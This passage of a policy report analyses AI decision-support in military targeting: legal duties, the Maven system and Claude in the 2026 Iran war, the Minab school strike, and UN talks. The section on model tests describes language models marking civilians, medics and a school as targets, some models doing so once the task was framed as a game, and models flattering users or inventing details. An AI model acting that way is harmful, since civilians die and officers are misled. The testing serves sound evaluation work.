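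Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo, Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz wrote a separate academic reply. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites it when criticising the assumption that errors in an AI-DSS matter little because a human will correct them. The four academics think human control over these systems is often superficial. They ask for safeguards to ensure that humans make the main legal assessments, and for more attention to how software gradually affects people's reasoning. They do not call for a ban or a new treaty.

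These replies overlap in authorship. Bode leads AutoNorms and signed the joint reply, and ICRAC's reply cites a 2024 blog post by Bo and Dorsey. Dorsey's policy note appeared in a series for GC REAIM. The agreement among the replies shows that a small research community has developed a consistent argument, but it does not amount to several independent findings.

### Verifying a target with a machine's help

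Dorsey and Bo concentrate on the duty to take precautions, which includes verifying the target. An officer who does not know why software flagged a man, or from what data, may not know enough to verify the target. ICRAC adds that the software's categories may be vague from the start. If the training labels say "operative" or "affiliate", a correct match shows only that the man resembles other people with that label, not that the law permits an attack on him.

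ICRAC's point about labels is sound, but its claim about the officer's knowledge goes too far if it means that officers must understand every tool they use. The law lets officers use radar and informants, though few could explain how a radar processes its echoes and none can be certain what an informant is thinking. They have to verify the target. If software finds a rocket launcher and a drone's camera then shows it, how the software found it hardly matters. The difficulty arises when an officer cannot explain the output and has no other evidence.

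The ICRC's recommended ban on using the output as the sole basis for an attack fits that case well. It would rule out the attack if nothing supported the score except the phone records behind it. The ban's effect depends largely on what counts as a separate source. An analyst's note that only repeats the score should not count, although it may look like a second source in the file.

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the law gives no figure for how much doubt that takes. If tests show that nine out of ten people on a list are fighters, a commander who attacks ten of them can expect to kill one civilian by mistake. A defender of the list could say that intelligence is rarely better than that. A critic could reply that the 90% describes the list as a whole and that nobody has yet checked the individual person being targeted.

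The critic's view seems closer to Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If an hour's work would identify the one civilian among the ten, the attacker must do that work, however accurate the list is. When no further check is possible, the attacker has only the percentage to go on, and lawyers can disagree about whether 90% is enough.

### Putting a number on civilian harm

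Dorsey argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a qualitative moral and legal judgement, and that it was already being replaced by numbers before AI arrived. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some allies have used. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill. If the estimate is below the cut-off, the strike may go ahead without higher-level approval.

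An AI-DSS makes this procedure faster because it can produce an estimate for every target on a long list, leaving staff only to compare each figure with the limit. But the figure covers only one side of the legal comparison. If the cut-off were ten, for example, a senior officer would have to decide on a strike that might kill 12 civilians to hit a rocket crew about to fire at a town. A local commander could approve a strike that might kill eight civilians to hit a low-ranking fighter asleep at home, even though this strike could be unlawful and the first lawful.

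An average can also leave out what the commander most needs to know. An estimate of eight deaths might mean that eight people live in the house, or that there is a 10% chance that 80 people are sheltering in the basement and a 90% chance that the house is empty. In the second case, a commander would have good reason to send a drone for another look.

Dorsey's argument is only partly right, because a cut-off is supposed to determine who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. A local commander must still judge proportionality when a strike falls below the cut-off. Staff let the number replace that judgement when they treat any strike below the cut-off as approved, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza. A force could develop the same habit using a printed table without AI.

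Estimates of civilian casualties can also improve a commander's judgement, because a commander without one may be guessing. Whoever produces the estimate must at least ask who is in the building, and investigators can later compare it with the actual deaths. The ICRC accepts computerised estimates as one source of information among several.

Dorsey also warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. If software estimates three deaths early on, the commander may settle on four or five even after learning that a family has moved in. This is plausible, but none of the military experiments in the earlier section tested anchoring on estimates of civilian harm. A figure from a human analyst could have the same effect. Software may worsen anchoring if its figures look more exact, or reduce it by updating the estimate and highlighting the change.

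### What a reasonable commander would do

Lawyers assess proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Dorsey describes this commander as trained, competent, acting in good faith and able to interpret an ambiguous situation. She worries that commanders who keep following AI recommendations will get worse at weighing such situations themselves.

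The legal standard might also shift. AutoNorms argues that how armed forces use these systems shapes what people come to accept as adequate oversight, though it does not discuss the reasonable commander. If nearly all commanders accepted any target with a score above a certain level, a tribunal might consider such acceptance reasonable. A commander who overrode the software and was wrong would then have more to explain than one who followed it, so agreeing with the software would be safest for a commander's career.

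But the usual level of care is not always "reasonable". In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two American tugs had lost barges in a storm after missing radio weather warnings. The appeals court held the tugs' owners liable even though hardly any tugs carried reliable radios at the time, because a whole trade can be careless. A court could likewise find that an entire air force had checked its targets too little.

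But few air strikes come before a court. Armed forces mostly interpret the standard themselves in manuals, training and internal inquiries, so it could shift for years before a judge objected. This is a prediction, and AutoNorms cites no case of it happening. The standard could also become stricter. If software that detects civilians became ordinary equipment, a commander who left it off would look negligent.

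### Time pressure that the attacker created

Dorsey warns that an AI-DSS can produce such long lists of targets that staff skip verification for lack of time. Their commander might then claim that verification was not feasible, since States commonly understand "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. The objection to this defence is that the attacker chose how many targets to generate and how many people would check them.

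In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day have 20 minutes for each of 300 daily nominations. If new software raises the number to 3,000, they have two minutes for each. The enemy did not cause this shortage of time, and the commander could ease it by hiring more reviewers, raising the threshold or leaving most of the list for another day.

The Protocol does not expressly prohibit an attacker from relying on urgency it created. Lawyers have to infer that rule from the duty to take constant care, and from the fact that Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. The inference is reasonable, because otherwise a force could escape the duty to verify by working faster. It also makes the people who set the pace responsible, rather than the reviewer who has two minutes.

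This argument does not apply to every hurried decision. A crew that sees an incoming missile did not create the emergency, and a commander may choose speed for a good reason, such as rescuing a surrounded unit. The argument is strongest for planned strikes on people who will probably be in the same place tomorrow, so waiting does little harm. The ICRC's advice on tactical patience suits those cases, but the ICRC asks armed forces only to "consider" how to keep the practice.

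ICRAC calls the argument for faster targeting circular, since each side needs the speed mainly because the other is pursuing it. It also questions whether faster targeting leads to military success or a better political outcome. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats speed as a benefit in itself. But ICRAC gives no evidence that a slower force would do as well, so it is unlikely to persuade a commander under artillery fire.

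### Whether existing law is enough

Someone could accept most of these concerns and still see no need for new rules. An officer who approves a strike without verifying the target already breaks the law, whatever software was involved. The ICRC itself says that the humans who use a system, not the system, must comply with the law. GC REAIM calls existing law a "solid foundation".

This is a good answer to the claim that AI-DSS operate in a legal vacuum, but it does not tell an officer how much checking is enough. Drivers have a general duty to take care, yet most countries also set speed limits because a limit is easier to follow and enforce. The ICRC similarly starts from existing law and adds recommendations on testing, sources and reviews. States could adopt some of these as orders or policy without negotiating a treaty.

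Supporters of AI can also cite the duty to take precautions. If software verifies targets more accurately than people do, the duty to do everything feasible may require forces to use it. Similarly, the tug owners lost their case because they had not provided a useful instrument. GC REAIM expects that military AI could improve precision, reduce harm to civilians and help to establish who did what. The ICRC has recommended that forces in cities use open online sources to find out where civilians are, and thinks AI could help to collect and summarise those sources.

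A duty to use AI would depend on evidence that it is more accurate at the specific task, in the place where the force is fighting. GC REAIM offers no error rates. It would also depend on the software's purpose, because a false alarm from a program that looks for civilians may lose the attacker an opportunity, while a mistake by a program that nominates targets may kill someone. A commander could therefore have a duty to use the first program but not the second, even if both were equally accurate.

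Another objection is that nobody should hold software to a stricter standard than human analysts without a reason. Analysts also make mistakes, have prejudices and cannot always explain their hunches, and informants lie. If an analyst and a program are each wrong about one person in ten, it seems arbitrary to accept the analyst's list and reject the program's.

One reason to treat software differently from human analysts is that analysts' mistakes are likely to vary and affect different people, while a program repeats the same mistake. A program that confuses ambulance drivers with couriers will flag ambulance drivers wherever it is used, so one group of civilians will bear most of the harm. Developers can correct the fault everywhere at once, but only after they discover it, so the ICRC's reviews after each use matter more for software than for a single analyst.

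Much of what the ICRC asks would also make sense for human sources. A commander should not bomb a house solely because one informant named the owner, and should want to know how often that informant has been wrong. A rule against relying on any single source of unknown accuracy would cover both people and software. It would also be harder to evade than a rule about AI, and evasion was the InterAgency Institute's concern.

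### Reviewing software as a weapon

States could act on some of this through the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires. The ICRC considers these reviews necessary for any AI-DSS that forms part of a weapon or influences how forces use one. In its submission, it also recommends that states consider similar reviews, at least as a matter of policy, for all AI-DSS involved in decisions to use force or detain people. Reviewers would have to account for automation bias and repeat the review whenever a change to the system altered its function or effects.

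Most targeting software would probably pass a traditional weapons review, because a careful staff could use it lawfully. The ICRC's version of the review is more demanding, because its result also depends on the people who use the system. Reviewers could give officers a list of targets with known errors and count how many errors they caught at different speeds. They could then approve the software on conditions such as a daily limit on nominations per officer.

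Frequent updates would make this difficult. Project Maven's developers retrained models overnight for the war in Ukraine, and a full legal review cannot keep up with that. If every update required one, commanders would either go without the improved model or turn the review into a formality. A state might instead set a standard test in advance and repeat the full review only when an updated model failed it or staff began using the software for something else. That would be faster, but the test would have to reflect conditions on the new battlefield.

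States also carry out these reviews on their own weapons. The ICRC does not ask them to publish the results, and many would probably refuse on grounds of secrecy. Israel, which uses these systems in war, gave the idea some support by suggesting legal reviews of "military AI capabilities" in its own reply. Outsiders still could not tell whether a review had tested the officers along with the software, or had found only that a human approves each strike.

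## Language models and the war on Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, ten months after the deadline for those submissions, and the United States used AI decision support in the war. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior American officials said the Maven Smart System helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons to strike them. By then the system included Claude, a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) made by the American company Anthropic.

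The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel struck more targets per day in Gaza in 2023 (429 over the first 35 days), although the two armies may count targets differently. Some people called the Iran campaign the "first AI war", but *AI, international law, and the Minab test* calls that label misleading. The use of a language model was new, and The Decoder describes it as the first large-scale use of generative AI by American forces in combat.

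### Maven at the start of the war

The most detailed public description of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which builds it, claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers that there are now roughly 80,000. On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. For 2027, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

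Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Now a user can identify a target, get a proposed course of action and order the strike in one system. Each time staff passed a target on, another person had a chance to notice something wrong with it. Using a single system may remove some of those chances, though much of the old work was probably wasted effort.

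Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command and ran the campaign, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools sifted huge amounts of data in seconds so leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. In the statement as Klare quotes it, Cooper does not say how long they spent on each target.

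CSIS asserts that the Maven Smart System can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. Its evidence concerns speed and staff numbers, such as 20 people matching the output of 2,000, and it gives no error rates. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures concern object recognition in images and are too old to show how well the system worked in Iran, but without newer data they make the claim about rigour harder to accept.

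### What Claude reportedly did

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to offer its models there, and Claude has so far provided all the language-model functions in the Maven Smart System.

Press accounts disagree about Claude's part in choosing targets. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Washington Post reported that the system containing Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One regards Claude as an add-on, arguing that Maven was already combining data and assessing damage before it had a language model. In Defense One's account, Claude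 makes no direct targeting recommendations but helps the other parts of the system work together, like a sophisticated interface.

According to a later article in The Decoder, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. American forces struck roughly that many targets that day, so the article may have combined the number struck with the Post's account of the system's suggestions.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if "interface" is read broadly. Suppose an officer types a request for the radar sites that most threaten a flight route. The model might turn the request into a database search, another program might return 60 sites, and the model might then write up the top ten with a reason for each. The model would have influenced which sites the officer reads about and why they seem important, even though another program found them. Klare says that commanders can list targets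 by type, rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes once the system has reviewed the damage reports. Maven also matches munitions with targets, which Defense One lists as one of Maven's three main functions. This function does not depend on Claude.

Claims about the time saved are equally hard to check. CSIS repeats an estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The estimate comes from one anonymous official, whom Katrina Manson interviewed for her book on Maven. No published account shows what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

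### What a language model adds to the risks

A language model writes text by repeatedly calculating how probable each possible next word or part of a word is, given the text so far, and picking one. To answer a question about a target, a system usually searches its databases first and gives the model the documents it finds. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that the model relies on statistical inference instead of verification, so some errors will always remain.

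An invented case shows how this could go wrong. The folder on a walled compound contains a 2012 report that identifies the compound as a naval barracks, two later reports that repeat this, and a 2019 note about a new wall and a brightly painted yard. An officer asks for a short summary.

- Hidden gaps: the model writes that three reports identify the site as a barracks. This is true, but all three go back to one observation, and the summary omits the note. It reads just as smoothly as a summary of recent, solid evidence would.
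- Invented details: the model adds that guards patrol the gate, because descriptions of barracks often mention guards. It produces true and false sentences in the same way, so the invented one sounds equally confident.
- Agreement with the user: the officer asks why the compound would make a good target, and the model supplies reasons. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. If the officer had asked what suggested that the site was no longer a barracks, the note might have come up.
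- Lost sources: someone pastes the summary into a briefing, and another program later treats the briefing as a source. An observation from 2012 now looks like a current assessment.

Errors in a language model's summary are harder to catch than a wrong label in drone video. To check a summary, the officer has to open the original documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. If the model invented an important detail in one summary out of 200, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five such summaries. Most reviewers would have read many accurate summaries before reaching the first one with an invented detail.

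The same technology could also reduce mistakes. CSIS quotes an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, and armed forces have similar backlogs of text. A language model could read every old note on every proposed target and list whatever counts against an attack. It could attach a dated source to each sentence it writes and warn that the newest image is seven years old. Someone would still have to open some of those sources, because a model can cite a genuine document that does not support the sentence. It also cannot use a document that its search does not find.

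### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Iran counts at least 168 dead (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). The Trump administration at first blamed Iran. But weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

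The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images indicate that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes to the site in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

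In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry into the Iran school attack told the New York Times that Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026). Officials also told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they put down to "human error in wartime".

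In September, officials involved in the fuller inquiry told Bloomberg that the causes included a series of smaller failures, and that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

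The two accounts are compatible, since the first explains how the school was put on a list and the second explains why nobody removed it. The table separates the ways AI could have contributed.

| Possible role of AI | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software mistook the school for a base | None; the database already listed the site as military | – |
| Maven ranked the site highly | Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it became a recommended target for the first day | How the ranking worked, and whether staff would have chosen the site anyway |
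| Staff trusted Maven to catch errors | Officials involved in the inquiry say so | Whether the people who handled this site were among them |
| Faster work left less checking | Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes | How long anyone spent on this site |
| Claude recommended or summarised the site | None | Any record of what it was used for |

The third row describes an error of omission, but in Skitka's experiment the aid was supposed to alert users to problems. If Palantir's account is right, Maven was never meant to detect old intelligence, so some staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Clear instructions about what the system did and did not check might have prevented that misunderstanding, but better software would not have.

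Other causes had little to do with AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. Outdated databases had also contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing, long before planners had AI tools.

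Old data is therefore the best-supported cause, and over-reliance on AI is a plausible contributing one. The evidence for over-reliance comes from anonymous officials describing a report that the Pentagon has not released. In October, Pentagon leaders intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion.

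In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. The mission did not settle the role of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, it saw reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another on the same day, in Lamerd, were war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

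Shortage of time is a weak excuse here, because the attacker chose the date. Dorsey had warned about this kind of self-created urgency. Pentagon planners had a real military reason to hit many targets at once, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But if staff had no time to check a fixed building like this one, they could have left it for a later wave.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check could well save lives, and it might have prevented this strike if it could have found the analyst's note. It also gives staff more reason to assume that the software will catch mistakes, so they need to know how many it misses. Central Command could measure this by adding outdated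 entries to a test database and counting how many the function misses.

### Tests of language models on targets

Soldiers began using language models in targeting before researchers had tested them much for that purpose. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) note that existing safety tests focus on general social risks and do not examine whether a model follows the rules that govern military operations, so they built a test for this. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that adoption has far outpaced testing. It calls for assessments of whether systems that assist people in war are fit for the conditions in which forces use them.

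*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), an early study, tested three language models in 90 simulated conflicts. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The average civilian casualty value of the strikes they would make rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. An armed force's choice of model therefore affects the risk to civilians, perhaps without the force realising it. All three models are now old, and no officer could overrule them in these simulations.

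The tests that attracted the most attention came from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models and has parts of the US government as customers. For its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 17 November, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

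For the drone images, Jaff and Ozerov built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine with about 200 camera views and also used real footage of the war, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news article on the tests. Four models chose at least one target in 71% to 79% of the drone trials. Some repeatedly marked ambulances, medics treating the wounded, journalists in press vests and soldiers with their hands up. The models marked possible targets or reported whether they could see people, as UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* explains. They did not have to decide on a strike, so in that respect the task resembles target nomination.

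Another exercise used satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the base. The researchers asked models to mark military targets and counted how often each one marked the school. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking it in 22 of 32 trials (69%), according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. OpenAI's models never marked it under ordinary requests, but when the researchers called the task a game, they marked it in 28% to 41% of trials. Their earlier score of zero may therefore reflect refusals more than better recognition of schools.

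The 69% figure comes from 32 trials, so chance alone gives it a margin of error from roughly 50% to 82%. The more serious limitation is that all the trials concern one site, which the researchers chose because American forces had already bombed it by mistake. A model that fails there might do better or worse on most other schools.

The tests do not show that Claude played any part in the real strike, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* states. Vals tested commercial models, not any versions that developers may supply to armed forces. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic told Bloomberg the examples were clearly against its rules and the tests measured image recognition, not competence in a real operation. That is fair, but analysts use such tools partly for image recognition. The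 results at least show that a model can give a wrong answer from a recent image, even one that contains the evidence the Minab planners lacked.

In one drone simulation, Claude helped identify four adults and two small children, who were then hit with explosives. Claude refused to continue only after the strike, writing that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people". A model inside a larger system may receive a picture and a narrow question without being told what the answer is for. Its refusals are then an unreliable safeguard, because it may not be able to tell a harmless request from one that leads to an attack.

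### Limits set by the companies

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026, according to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. President Donald Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Olson notes that the order came hours before the attack on Iran, in which Central Command used the model anyway.

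The restriction on autonomous weapons would have done little to protect human judgement in the Iran campaign, because an officer who approved a list from Claude in a few seconds would still have complied. A limit that addressed automation bias would have to cover the approval itself, for example by requiring the officer to have access to the sources and to record what was checked. A company could write this into a contract, but it could hardly check whether anyone complied on a classified network.

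Companies also have limited power to withhold the technology. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, although CSIS does not know which of them, if any, will replace Claude in Maven. Anthropic expects even models far less capable than the most advanced ones to have intelligence and military uses.

Replacing the model is also a safety problem. In both the 2025 simulations and the Vals tests, models given the same task differed greatly. Officers who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong may not recognise its successor's mistakes, and they could transfer their trust in Claude to the new model before anyone has tested it on their work.

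## From submissions to a structured dialogue, 2025–2026

In June 2025 the Secretary-General recommended that states take concrete steps towards a process on military AI. Over the next sixteen months they agreed to a three-day discussion, held it in Geneva and voted in the First Committee for a "structured dialogue" as the next stage. None of this limits how an armed force may use an AI-DSS. Support for continued talks stayed high, but in 2025 the United States and Israel, whose targeting systems are the best documented, switched from voting for the resolution to voting against it.

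### Resolution 80/58 and the American vote

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a second resolution on military AI in October 2025. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record of the debate, the Dutch delegate calls the plan gradual and says the sponsors "do not presume a fixed endpoint". The main new element was three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, which the Assembly decided to hold in resolution 80/58, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The exchanges would be open to every state and to the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies, and would cover the Secretary-General's conclusions, proposals for norms and possible next steps. The office would then give the First Committee a written factual summary.

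The committee approved the draft on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives 166 in favour. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, though the published document is dated 5 December. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. A year earlier, the first resolution had passed in committee by 165 to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed, according to United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

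The American delegation gave sovereignty as its main reason. It said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that the resolution risked leading to a regime with central control over a critical technology and over American troops. Resolution 80/58 itself creates no such control, because it sets up three days of discussion and the Assembly cannot bind its members. The concern about where it could lead is harder to dismiss, because the sponsors had deliberately left open where the process would end, and some of the states that voted for the resolution do want binding rules.

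The United States did not object to the subject. Its delegation cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for AI, and welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. Klare links the vote to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI and to technology executives' complaints about international controls. These motives probably explain the vote better than the wording of the text does, since according to the Dutch, the Geneva meeting was the main change from a text the United States had sponsored the year before.

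States disagreed over whether human rights law, as well as humanitarian law, applies to military AI, a question that matters directly for software that scores people. The resolution affirms that it does, and the United States rejected this. India voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the two paragraphs that say so, because it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. One of those paragraphs drew 12 abstentions, the most of any paragraph the committee voted on separately.

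Humanitarian law mainly governs what happens in and around an attack. Human rights law also protects privacy, so it gives people some grounds to object when an army collects a whole population's phone records to train a model, long before anyone approves a strike. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) makes this case, arguing that human rights law binds states in war and peace and covers the development of a system as well as its use. If India and the United States are right, a programme like Skynet or Lavender would face few international limits until someone acted on one of its scores.

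Russia's objections were more detailed than the American ones. It repeated its complaint about the word "responsible" and thought the sponsors exaggerated the dangers of a technology that can reduce errors. It also said the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost, though the UN secretariat estimated the cost of the Geneva meeting at only about $77,600, so cost is unlikely to have been decisive. Russia complained that the draft did not explain how the discussion would run, what part observers would play or who would approve the final report. It expected a repeat of the consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, where in its view a small number of states had restated familiar positions.

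Some states that voted in favour were also dissatisfied, but because they wanted a stronger text. Mexico objected that the sponsors had resisted clear references to human control. Egypt said that nobody should refer to human control "in a thinned out manner" when lives are at stake, and that the opportunities of AI should not receive the same weight as its risks. The 167 votes therefore show that most states want the UN to discuss the subject, but not that they agree on how closely a human must examine a target.

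The REAIM summit that Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026 better showed how many governments would endorse something more specific. About 35 of some 85 participating countries endorsed its statement of principles, but the United States and China did not. At the first summit, 58 countries had agreed on the Call to Action. A government risks very little by voting for another meeting, but members of its parliament can later bring up principles it has signed, even if they are not binding.

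### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, about two months after the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants discussed the Maven Smart System and its use in Iran, but the United States, which had used it there, stayed away, so no American delegate was present to answer questions. A delegate might not have said much about a classified system, but could at least have described the rules for approving a target.

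The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divided 18 hours of meetings into 13 sessions. A 90-minute session on the second morning covered decision support and the use of force in general. The speakers were a legal adviser from the ICRC and Ingvild Bode, who leads AutoNorms. The organisers asked participants what forms of supervision, override or "decision-validation" are necessary, especially when a decision could have strategic consequences. They also drew attention to decisions made under time pressure. The agenda does not mention automation bias, but participants could have raised it in response to the question about validation.

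The session on the first stages of a system's life may have mattered as much for AI-DSS, because it dealt with the people who choose the training examples and thresholds, and an approving officer can rarely undo their decisions. The organisers wanted particular emphasis on how early choices about data affect what a system later does, and they invited states to describe how they test. A speaker from Microsoft took part.

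Much of the remaining time went to preliminaries. One session covered the meaning of "military domain" and "responsibility". These terms needed discussion because Russia, Iran and Mexico had all objected to the word "responsible", and Belarus had abstained on the resolution partly because it lacked clear definitions. But the organisers left only one hour for proposed norms and two for next steps.

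According to Klare, many governments and campaigners warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat, leaving less time for informed human judgement and increasing the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure. Most agreed that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to work out what the General Assembly might do in the autumn.

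Russia attended the meeting, although it had voted against holding it. A researcher from its foreign ministry's diplomatic academy was on the agenda as a speaker on current trends. A state that wants to prevent binding rules has a good reason to take part in a UN process it opposes.

### A moratorium on AI in targeting decisions

Campaigners came to Geneva with a stricter demand than most of them had made in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) joins Stop Killer Robots in calling on states to stop using any AI system, including generative AI, "as the basis for targeting decisions". In its 2025 submission, Stop Killer Robots had asked states to prevent unacceptable uses of AI-DSS but had not asked them to suspend the systems. Privacy International called for a similar moratorium on AI for the use of force and gave decision-support systems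 as its example.

Under the proposal of Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the moratorium would last until states had met several conditions:

- Data: systems that contribute to the use of force must not use unreliable data, or data gathered in breach of human rights.
- Human control: the speed and scale of operations must stay within what users can mentally handle.
- Real decisions: nobody may automate a life-and-death decision in practice, and someone must always deliberate with adequate information.
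- Technical standards: every system must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states must be open about its uses and effects.

The moratorium's scope depends heavily on the words "the basis". Suppose that software finds a rocket launcher in a satellite image and a drone crew then sees the launcher too. On a narrow reading, the crew's own observation is the basis for the attack, so the moratorium allows it. On a wide reading, the moratorium forbids the attack because it would not have happened without the software. The narrow reading is close to the ICRC's rule against relying on an output alone. The wide reading would suspend most of what Maven does.

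Neither reading should stop a crew from using software to spot civilians and call off an attack, because the software's output would then be a reason not to strike. Privacy International's wording is less clear on this point, since software that detects civilians during an attack is arguably also an AI system "for the use of force".

The conditions for ending the moratorium are a harder problem. Human Rights Watch accepts that testing can only partly show how a learned system will fail. If "explainable" means that someone can trace how the model reached its result, and Wood and Rebera are right that this is impossible for virtually all such systems, the moratorium would never end and states would have good reason to call it a ban. Many systems could meet the condition if it means only that users can see and check the sources behind a nomination.

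A weapons review could turn the vague-sounding condition about users' mental capacities into a daily limit by testing officers on lists with known errors. The test might also show that officers miss too many errors at any speed.

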